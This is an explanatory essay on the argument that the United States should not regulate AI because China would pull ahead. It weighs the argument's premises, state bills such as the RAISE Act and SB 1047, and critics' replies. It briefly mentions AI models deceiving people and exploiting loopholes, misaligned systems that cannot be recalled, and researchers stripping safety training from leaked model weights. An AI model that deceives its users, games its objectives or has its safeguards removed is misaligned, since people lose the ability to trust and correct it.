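# The US–China race argument against AI regulation, and whether common international rules are feasible

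## The race argument and its premises

In American debates over artificial intelligence (AI), the race argument is the claim that the United States should not restrict its AI developers, because China would not restrict its own and would pull ahead. Officials, companies and campaign groups have used it against state safety laws, privacy bills, antitrust proposals and calls to slow AI development.

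New York's RAISE Act drew a particularly plain version of the race argument. The Act requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents to the state. The legislature passed it in June 2025. That November, while Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it, a political fund called Leading the Future announced a campaign to keep one of the bill's sponsors, state assembly member Alex Bores, out of Congress. The fund's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, told CNBC (2025) that the bill was typical of a patchwork of state legislation that would hold the United States back and "open the door for China" to take the lead in AI. At its launch that summer, the fund had promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as Fortune (2025) reported. Its funders include the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI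 co-founder Greg Brockman, and it had raised more than $125 million by February 2026, according to Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026).

Hochul signed the bill in December 2025. Bores lost his primary the following June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same bill (Axios, *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). The result is therefore poor evidence of what voters thought of the race argument.

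Moffatt and Vlasto wanted "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework", and much of their complaint concerned the cost of complying with many different state laws. That complaint does not depend on China, and a single federal law would resolve it. Their reference to China adds the separate claim that a rival gains whatever American developers lose.

The race argument predates today's chatbots. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traced it through earlier fights over antitrust and privacy. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill, arguing that the country was in a global race with China over AI.

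### Four premises

Put in full, the argument against any given rule has four premises:

1. The rule would slow American developers by an amount that matters.
2. China would not adopt a similar rule.
3. Falling behind China would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.
4. No agreement can bind both countries.

If any of the premises is false, the conclusion does not follow. The premises also have to hold for the particular rule under discussion. A two-year halt to training would be far more burdensome than a duty to report accidents, so someone could accept the race argument against the halt but reject it against the reporting duty.

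The claim that regulation slows innovation has official backing. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), attributes the American lead partly to the fact that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Bores disagrees. He told the news outlet NOTUS that regulation need not slow innovation. If he is right about a given rule, the United States can adopt it without settling any question about China. This is an empirical dispute, best measured in the weeks or months of delay a rule causes.

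Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, assumed that China would not restrain its technology companies when she warned in 2019 that they "are not going to be broken up". Soon afterwards, the Chinese government tightened antitrust enforcement against Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest. The AI Now Institute also listed a growing body of Chinese data-protection law. This precedent does not settle what China will do about AI, but it shows that the premise needs checking each time. If China restrains its AI developers for its own reasons, the United States can match those restraints without a signed agreement and leave the gap between the countries roughly unchanged.

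American politicians have described the stakes in very strong terms. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's warning that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." It also quotes Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, as saying that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Representative Brian Mast and Senator Jim Banks have voiced alarm at any erosion of the US lead.

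Warnings of this kind usually compare leading with losing, but a rule seldom poses that choice. If the United States were twelve months ahead and a rule delayed it by one month, it would still be eleven months ahead, and the relevant comparison would be between the harm prevented and the value of that month. If the lead were only a few weeks, the same rule could put China ahead. Rules also accumulate, which is a fair objection to assessing them one at a time. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, accept that American superiority has some marginal value but deny that it justifies abandoning ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Their view supports some rules even if the United States loses ground and China does nothing in return.

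The premise about agreements needs the most careful reading, because people reject a deal with China on two different grounds. Some think a deal could not work, since neither side could verify that the other was keeping it, while others think a deal would be undesirable even if it worked. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the second view from Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, who wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The race argument requires the first view. If Washington turned down a workable agreement, China's freedom to race ahead would be partly an American choice, and it would be odd to cite that freedom as a fixed fact that rules out domestic law. Someone who thinks a deal could work has reason to seek common rules first,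 and may still think unilateral rules unwise.

People take three broad positions on the race argument. Those who accept all four premises want to hold off on regulation while China competes. Others would regulate whatever China does, because they think the rules would burden developers little, expect China to restrain its own developers, or consider the harm at home worse than losing ground to China. These reasons support rather different laws. Those who reject only the premise about agreements want the two countries to agree on minimum rules. In practice, people mix these positions. A senator might back incident reporting now, oppose a unilateral pause, and favour a joint one.

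### Three things called a race

*America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a federal website, opens by saying that America is in a race. It says that whoever builds the largest ecosystem will "set the global standards and reap the economic and security rewards". This claim treats separate contests as one, although different rules affect them differently.

One contest is to build the most capable model. The rules that affect it cover training and release: testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, safety plans, incident reports and, at the strictest, a pause. A head start would matter most if AI systems became good enough to improve themselves, since each improvement would then speed the next. Arbel and Tokson doubt that such gains would compound fast enough to keep a rival behind for long. They also argue that ideas spread quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model built to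 reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and disclosed little about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. They contrast this with stealth aircraft and the machines that print advanced chips, where leads have lasted decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill.

A second contest is to put AI to wide use in the economy, at home and in export markets. Privacy law, consumer protection, professional licensing and limits on building data centres all affect this contest. Testing rules for the newest models have little effect on it, because a hospital or an insurer can do a great deal with last year's models. The rewards are large, but an early leader may not keep them. Arbel and Tokson see few of the network effects that would protect its position, and they note that many users switch models based on price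 and convenience, though they grant that durable advantages could still emerge.

The third contest is for military advantage. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, ordering AI into a range of military systems, said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its makers intend. The relevant rules govern weapons, military procurement and how much a commander may delegate to a machine. A law like the RAISE Act regulates companies and affects the armed forces only through the models they buy. This contest has no obvious end. Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting military win would require conquering the rival, wrecking its ability to do AI research, or threatening it into permanent submission.

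Speakers often mistakenly combine the stakes of the military contest and the costs of regulating commercial products into one argument. Someone who objects to a privacy bill on national-security grounds has to show how that bill would weaken the armed forces.

### Models, compute and controls

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers need something they can measure, and they often choose training compute: the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is

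training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold that appears in American state law. The count is only a stand-in for ability. Models like o1 also gain from computing for longer when they answer, and a training total leaves that out.

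An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can run or modify it. Copies cross borders, and the developer cannot recall them. DeepSeek, for example, built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta. Even if the parameters are secret, a competitor can train its own model on the original's answers, a technique known as distillation. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, documented more than 16 million exchanges that three Chinese companies had with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Such leakage weakens the case for racing, because faster progress at home also helps competitors abroad. It also limits what domestic regulation can do, because regulators cannot reach models that foreign developers publish.

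Export controls are government limits on selling or transferring chips, equipment, software or know-how abroad. They protect a lead by slowing the rival, and they affect all three contests because laboratories, businesses and armies use the same chips. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced American AI chips that would require data-centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to obtain US licences. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that the rule aims to keep China from using these chips through data centres abroad.

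Baseline rules are a short list of minimum requirements that several countries apply to AI developers, in addition to any rules each country sets for itself. For example, countries could all require developers to test whether frontier models can help people make biological weapons. Baseline rules do not require the United States and China to agree about censorship, privacy or copyright.

### "Super intelligence"

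On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order takes its definition from the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set, including spam filters. Existing rules, contracts and grants keep the old wording, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

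Researchers and companies have long used "superintelligence", written as one word, in a different sense, to mean a still hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Policymakers use both senses. Six days before the order, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) on a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to ban artificial superintelligence, by which he meant the hypothetical kind. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that Washington and Beijing agreed to that same month concerns AI in general. California's governor has told state agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence", and even federal departments mix the terms.

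### The situation in early December 2026

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for a slowdown, Trump answered in September that "whoever wins AI wins", and on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), the heads of OpenAI and Google also support a coordinated slowdown, while Congress remains divided and China is pursuing its own rules. Trump's June order explicitly withholds authority for mandatory licensing of AI models, the Indian newspaper Eastern Mirror reported. A Democrat and a Republican in the House have circulated a draft bill that would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory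 Standard*). It would also preempt state laws on model development for three years, meaning that federal law would override them. Trump and Xi Jinping, who met three times during the year, have agreed to set up a direct line for warnings about serious AI incidents, though the White House's September announcement did not define an incident.

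## The case for holding back rules while China competes

Vice President JD Vance set out the Trump administration's case early and in full at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025, three weeks after taking office. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He attributed America's lead to an open regulatory environment that had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He also questioned who benefits from safety rules, saying that the companies asking for them are often those that already dominate a market, while smaller firms pay "endless legal compliance costs" under Europe's data-protection law.

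Most of that speech did not depend on competition with China. Vance made the connection three months later, in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). When Douthat raised the idea of a pause, Vance replied that he did not know whether it would be wise, because China might not pause too. His remark about Americans "enslaved" to Chinese-run AI came from that answer.

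In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". In a passage quoted by Arbel and Tokson, the plan compared the AI race with the Moon landings: "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Its main goal was dominance, and it directed agencies to cut red tape. But it also called for research into how AI models reach their answers and for federal testing of frontier models for national-security risks.

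Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has gone further than the plan. In June 2026 he told the Economic Club of New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", which he ranked above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

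Bessent's ranking has a logic that a simple inequality makes clear. Leaving other costs aside, a rule is worth having if

harm prevented > increase in the chance of losing to China × cost of losing.

If losing were ten thousand times as bad as the harm a rule prevents, the rule would fail the test even if it raised the chance of losing by only 0.02 percentage points. Someone who believes the stakes are that high can therefore object to quite small delays. But the same reasoning supports any rule that slightly reduces the chance of a similarly large AI catastrophe. It is also no reason to oppose a rule that doesn't affect who wins.

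President Trump's position is less absolute than his best-known lines suggest. In September 2026 he said that "we can put guardrails", though he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warnings about "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang). In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but that its bad elements needed careful management. He opposed robust regulation in the same speech, and said of rules that would stifle AI that "we won't allow that to happen" (Business Standard). House Speaker Mike Johnson also wants "some guardrails", as long as the United States keeps its edge. Neither man has specified which rules he would accept.

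### Military power in a race without an end

Prasad and Welch make an independent version of the case in *AI Race*, an essay that the newsletter ChinaTalk published while an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training was circulating. They distinguish between definite and indefinite races. A definite race has a finish line, and only the order at that line matters. In an indefinite race nobody wins for good, so each competitor's position matters throughout. Their example of an indefinite race is the naval contest between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either side could answer the other's new battleships with more of its own, and Germany feared that it would be open to attack whenever its fleet fell behind.

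A common criticism of the race argument, made by Arbel and Tokson, is that AI competition has no finish line and so is not a race worth running at all costs. Prasad and Welch accept that there is no finish line but conclude that the United States must stay ahead at all times.

They argue that military strength depends on the economy. Drawing on the economic historian Mark Harrison, they note that Germany and Japan had the better forces early in the Second World War, but the Allies' larger industrial base eventually overwhelmed them. American car factories helped to produce tanks and aircraft. They argue that AI could move from civilian to military use even more easily, because the same systems can speed up research, run logistics and make factories more efficient. If so, a country that restrained its commercial AI would indirectly weaken its armed forces.

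Prasad and Welch also argue that even a temporary pause could lead China to attack Taiwan. If the pause let China briefly draw level with the United States, and China's leaders did not expect this to last, they might decide to attack while they could. The essay borrows the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" from the historian Nick Mulder, who uses it for the now-or-never pressure felt by leaders who expect their country's position to worsen.

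The mechanism is plausible, but it also works in the other direction. In the essay's example, Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected their dependence on America to keep growing. If China saw the American lead widen every year, it would face similar pressure to act early. The argument therefore supports a steady balance of power at least as well as it supports the largest possible American lead. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if "existential safety concerns" become overwhelming, so their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous AI proves to be.

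Elected officials make the military claim more bluntly. Vance told the radio host Glenn Beck that keeping America's lead would be critical in the coming years, and Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* summarised the interview as a warning about military defence. Senator Jim Banks said in March 2026 that if China wins, "they'll seize the moment and dominate us", according to his office's *Sen. Banks on AI* (2026).

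### Why a small lead might grow

In April 2026, Bessent put the American lead at only three to six months, Curtis reported in *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*. People who make the race argument have two reasons to think a lead this small is still worth protecting.

One reason is the worry, raised by Prasad and Welch, that the gap between the American and Chinese economies could widen exponentially if China developed economically transformative AI first. If AI raised China's annual growth to 10% while America's stayed at 2%, China's economy would grow by about a quarter relative to America's in three years, but by less than 1% in a month. On this account, the danger comes mostly from a long delay.

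A short delay could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. Suppose that model ability, on some scale, doubles every year. A developer three months ahead has models about 19% better than its rival's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead would make its models eight times as good as the rival's. The leader might use those three months to gain an advantage that the rival could not undo, for example in weapons or cyberattacks.

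Arbel and Tokson doubt such compounding because technologies usually meet diminishing returns, and because measured gains from adding computing power have been much slower than exponential. They expect chips, industrial capacity and electricity to become the bottlenecks, and China may have advantages in some of these. Their objection is a strong argument against a permanent lead but a weaker one against a brief, very large lead, since bottlenecks might take effect only after a period of fast growth.

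The other reason concerns cybersecurity and does not require runaway progress. In an article republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), Representative Brian Mast argues that even a six-day lead matters. If the United States were first to have a model that finds security flaws, it could spend those days working to "plug the holes", while China could use the same lead to attack. Anthropic's Mythos, which Bessent praised as a breakthrough that would keep America ahead, is such a model. Anthropic describes it as highly adept at finding software vulnerabilities and at first released it only to selected partners.

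Six days is very little time to repair software across an economy, but the basic point holds for longer leads. It supports developing such a model first but gives little reason to release it quickly, because defenders can use the model before the public can. A rule requiring a period of testing or restricted access before general release could therefore give defenders more time, provided it did not slow development.

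### Whose technology the world adopts

The Action Plan's claim that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards is partly about markets and partly about values. In Paris, Vance told foreign governments that "authoritarian regimes" had used AI to surveil people, censor speech and rewrite history. He named no country in that passage, but he plainly meant China when he compared cheap AI to subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment. He warned that buying such products risked "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would seize its information infrastructure.

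A country that builds its public services on a foreign supplier's models and data centres can become dependent on that supplier, because switching later may be costly. It also takes on the supplier's choices about privacy or permitted speech. Banks has called the competition "a moral fight" for similar reasons, Fortune (2026) reported from a forum for lawmakers and technology executives.

This argument gives Washington good reason to care about price, reliability and openness to foreign buyers. It is less relevant to testing rules for frontier models. A foreign health ministry might even prefer a product whose maker had to test it. The administration's chip controls probably deter foreign buyers more than a reporting requirement would, because they require some foreign data-centre operators to seek American licences.

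### Rules that only some developers obey

OpenAI made this case in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which was collecting advice for the Action Plan. The company argued that America's lead was narrow and shrinking, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It proposed that companies work with the federal government voluntarily and in return receive relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. It said state rules would bind American companies more tightly than Chinese ones and so help China. It also argued that American developers needed a legal right to train on copyrighted works to keep up with Chinese developers, who would train on whatever data they liked.

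This argument makes two claims. The first is that American regulators lack jurisdiction over Chinese developers. California can fine a company that trains models in San Francisco, but it cannot inspect a laboratory in Hangzhou. The second is that China might sign a common rule and then break it, as Banks implied when he said that the country "is going to lie, steal, and cheat".

The jurisdiction claim is strongest against rules on how developers train models and much weaker against rules on products, because a state can apply the same requirements to all companies that sell to its residents, wherever they trained their models. Open-weight models fall in between, since a state can regulate a business that offers one but can hardly stop residents from downloading it. The honesty claim applies to international agreements and gives no direct reason to reject a domestic law whose benefits at home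 exceed its costs.

Not all companies that accepted the idea of a race drew OpenAI's conclusions. Anthropic also stressed American leadership in its submission that month, but its main requests included tighter export controls on chips and stronger federal capacity to test models for security risks.

### Safety from the front

Trump told reporters in September 2026 that winning would help address the risks of AI. Companies have given a more detailed argument. In a 2023 essay on its approach to safety, Anthropic reasoned that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in the most capable models, so researchers need access to those models to study and correct it. Building them is very expensive, so in practice safety researchers have to work at, or closely with, a leading company. Such a company can also influence the industry's habits. If only the careful developers slowed down, the others would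 have the most capable models.

This is a serious argument against leaving the frontier, but it does not show that developers should move as fast as they can. They could study their latest model for longer before training the next. Dario Amodei made much the same point in September, when he called for a slowdown to let safety measures catch up, and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Garekar reports that Trump and his allies have dismissed such concerns as overblown or self-serving. Vance has expressed a similar suspicion of large companies that ask for regulation.

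### Three disputes over state law

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the rules should be federal because AI is important to American competitiveness and national security. Wiener replied that OpenAI had criticised none of the bill's provisions in the letter.

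Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, but for different reasons. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. The race argument was part of the dispute, but the veto doesn't show that it decided the outcome. A year later Newsom signed a narrower law requiring transparency from frontier developers.

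**The ten-year moratorium.** In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters relied heavily on the argument about competition with China. Arbel and Tokson report that the head of a technology trade group called the measure "important in the race against China", and that advertisements warned "we can't let China get the upper hand". Senator Ted Cruz, the measure's leading advocate in the Senate, argued that the way to beat China was "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European style regulations".

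The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Many of the Republicans who voted against it shared Cruz's view of China. They objected that it would have blocked state laws such as those protecting children online and musicians' voices from imitation. Such laws have little to do with who builds the most capable model, so the race argument was a weak reason for a moratorium this broad.

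Republican leaders tried late in 2025 to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill and failed. In December, Trump signed an executive order that presented conflicting state laws as a handicap in a race with foreign adversaries. The order told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order, and Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

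The bipartisan draft bill in the House pairs preemption with a federal duty to disclose catastrophic risks. This would give developers much of what they want, but it would not satisfy anyone who believes that every federal duty helps China.

### Racing and negotiating at once

The US administration warns against slowing down, but it has also agreed to talk with China about shared risks. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, the two delegations discussed a protocol on best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. These talks seem hard to reconcile with the argument that China cannot be trusted and that speed matters above all.

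Bessent replies that the US lead makes the talks possible. He told CNBC during the summit that keeping ahead was "of utmost importance" and was the reason for Beijing's interest in guardrails (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He doubted that China would hold the same discussions if it were ahead. He repeated the argument in New York in June, concluding that "we have to stay ahead".

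The administration also limits what it will discuss. Both governments have reason to fear a terrorist with a powerful model, whichever is ahead, so cooperating against that threat need not slow either one down. According to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026), Trump told the United Nations in September that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view, a narrow arrangement between two governments is acceptable but an international regulator is not.

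Domestic policy has followed a similar pattern. Bessent took a larger role in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models could expose critical infrastructure, including the Federal Reserve's payment systems (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*). In 2026 Trump postponed an order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". Less than two weeks later he signed one that asked companies to share advanced models with the government before release, but kept this voluntary.

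The reply is coherent, though Bessent's claim about China's motives is hard to test. China's foreign ministry gave another reason for the talks: the two leading AI powers needed to work together on governance. Beijing may also fear some of the same dangers. If Bessent is right, a lead of a few months is a bargaining advantage that could soon disappear, so there is reason to seek firm commitments early. His position also implies that at least some agreements with China are worth attempting, so people who make the race argument cannot dismiss every common rule in advance.

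Trump's last meeting with Xi that year did not settle the question of AI regulation. On the day he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he would not allow robust regulation, he also said that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). When asked what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition".

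## The case for regulating whatever China does

Some critics of the race argument want the United States to regulate its AI developers even if China signs no international agreement and doesn't change its domestic policy. These critics dispute different premises, so one of their objections can be wrong without weakening the others.

### Whether deregulation makes a country safer

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, shares his opponents' goal of national security. He asks whether deregulation makes a country safer, leaving aside whether the race is real. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every extra month of speed adds more to national security than any safety rule could, so a government should win first and regulate later. This belief holds only if extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow developers enough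 to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than hurried, lightly supervised releases take away.

Abiri rejects all three assumptions. He cites Stanford University's AI Index as evidence against a lasting lead. In a ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American private investment in AI was almost twelve times China's in 2024. He also argues that well-designed rules often speed companies up. Most of his article tests the remaining assumption, about the balance of security gained and lost, over three periods.

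In the near term (about a year), Abiri sees propaganda and cyberattacks as the main threats. In May 2023 a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down share prices. Scholars most often propose tamper-evident records of where an image or video came from, a duty on platforms to disclose how they rank content, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. AI companies voluntarily promised some of these measures, but Abiri says they have introduced them sporadically at best. He concludes that a government that refuses to require these measures is helping its adversaries.

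These remedies act largely on the platforms where Americans see the fakes, and Congress can regulate those platforms even if Russian or Chinese propagandists never label what they make. A defender of the race argument would do better to answer that the remedies barely affect how a developer trains a frontier model or when it releases one, so someone could support them all and still oppose pre-release testing. Abiri's near-term case therefore counts against sweeping proposals such as the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim about the contest to build the most capable model.

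Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots*, written when AI agents were new, extends the point about disorder. It argues that if mass unemployment and large numbers of partisan bots threw American society into chaos while China's more cautious government kept order, America would have lost without any Chinese attack. The essay calls this more plausible than conquest or economic strangulation, but it doesn't estimate how likely such chaos is. Adopting AI slowly also has economic costs.

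Abiri considers biological weapons the chief concern over one to three years. A language model can supply laboratory protocols and help an amateur correct mistakes that once took trained colleagues to fix. The safeguards he discusses include testing models before release, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and closer scrutiny of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. He argues that unless the law requires such safeguards, competition rewards companies that skip them.

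The obvious objection is that terrorists could download a Chinese open-weight model instead. Abiri himself accepts that one country's rules are likely to be inadequate against dangers that cross borders. He also presents evidence that Chinese developers catch up quickly. If they match American models within months, safeguards on American models may delay terrorists by only months. The objection applies less to DNA screening, because an American supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used.

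American restraint might also slow Chinese developers, to the extent that they follow American ones, because they would have fewer advances to follow. Abiri quotes the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it.

Beyond three years, Abiri considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at planning, reasoning and other strategically important tasks. He argues that nobody could recall or repair a misaligned system of this kind after release, so the checks have to come first. He also answers three arguments for racing:

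- **Democracies must build AGI first to give it good values.** Abiri replies that rivals need only acquire and modify the winner's system. The parameters of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, and researchers later showed that they could cheaply strip the safety training from its successor.
- **Safety researchers need access to the most capable models.** Abiri answers that they already have it and still struggle to stop models from deceiving people or exploiting loopholes. He adds that rules can leave room for research. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, agreed on containment measures at Asilomar, California, in 1975, and then carried on under official guidelines.
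- **A leader's advantages compound, while its safety discoveries spread to everyone.** Abiri points to the Chemical Weapons Convention as a case in which early rules helped the countries that followed them. This is weak support for acting alone, because the convention is a treaty with many parties.

He also concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. The speed at which rivals caught up in 2024 does not rule out a decisive lead once AI speeds up its own development, because that acceleration had barely begun then.

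### A story told mostly in America

In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, disputes that the race exists in the form Americans usually describe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". "Superintelligence" here has its older, hypothetical sense.

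Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny that China competes in AI. His earlier paper with Cave, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), noted that talk of a race partly reflected real changes, including China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. It distinguished the risks of such talk from the risks of an actual race, and warned about incentives to cut corners. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also argued that the "AI arms race" narrative was itself creating significant new risks.

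Arbel and Tokson describe how claims of an AI race could start one. American officials announce a race and speed up investment. Beijing sees this as a sign of hostile intent and invests more. The American officials then cite the Chinese spending as proof that the race was real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to another, and both end up less secure.

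Defenders of the race argument can reply that Chinese leaders did not need Americans to give them the idea of a race. In 2018 Xi Jinping told officials to take the high ground in core AI technologies, though he was talking about technological leadership in general and not superintelligence. Abiri, a critic of racing, says leaders in Beijing similarly describe AI as a contest for national survival. He and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore disagree about how far the race is an American invention.

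Another reply is that the origin of the race no longer matters. If American talk has already provoked China into racing, dropping the talk might not stop China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as finding it plausible that AI could one day let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely, which is the outcome that worries his opponents.

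Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument does more to weaken the premise that China would not adopt similar rules than to support any particular American law. If Beijing responds to what Washington does, American restraint might encourage Chinese restraint, and the race argument's assumption that China's conduct is fixed would be wrong. Establishing how strongly Beijing responds would take evidence beyond the history of the phrase "AI race."

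### Companies with something to gain

The AI Now Institute says the race argument is popular because large technology companies find it useful. In 2021 the House was considering bills to curb the dominant online platforms. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper that presented the bills as threats to national security. The association complained, among other things, that new limits on mergers would bind American companies but not their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by the large technology companies.

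In privacy disputes, companies have contrasted American restrictions with the free access to personal data they say Chinese companies have. Mark Zuckerberg warned that requiring consent for facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind their Chinese competitors.

In disputes over subsidies, the race argument supports more government involvement. A commission created by Congress and led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt warned that concentration in the AI industry threatened American competitiveness. Officials then designed a public computing programme for researchers, but AI Now expected it to rent its infrastructure from the few companies that dominated the industry. AI Now also points out that advocates are inconsistent when they contrast American free enterprise with China's state-directed economy, then propose that the American government direct money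 to AI.

None of this shows that the race argument is wrong. A speaker's interest matters more when listeners have to take a claim on trust than when they can check it, for example by reading a merger bill to see whether it would exempt foreign buyers. A company that says a testing rule would delay its next model by six months gains from giving a high figure, and only the company knows its schedule. A legislator has good reason to ask for the underlying documents or look for an independent estimate. Interest also affects which facts the public hears, because companies pay to publicise the ones that help them.

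Claims for and against regulation should be judged on their merits, whoever makes them. Abiri's job at a Chinese university does not weaken his figures, which readers can check against the AI Index. Even if Vice President Vance is right about why large companies ask for safety rules, the rules might still prevent accidents.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign threats. The best-known American examples date from the 1950s.

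At a Moscow air show in July 1955, Western observers counted 28 new long-range Bison bombers, apparently because some of the aircraft flew past twice. American intelligence then projected several hundred Soviet heavy bombers by about 1960, and the highest forecasts reached 800. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and found far fewer bombers than analysts had feared. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers.

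Fear of a missile gap followed. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A US National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 projected that the Soviet Union could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, and the United States was well ahead.

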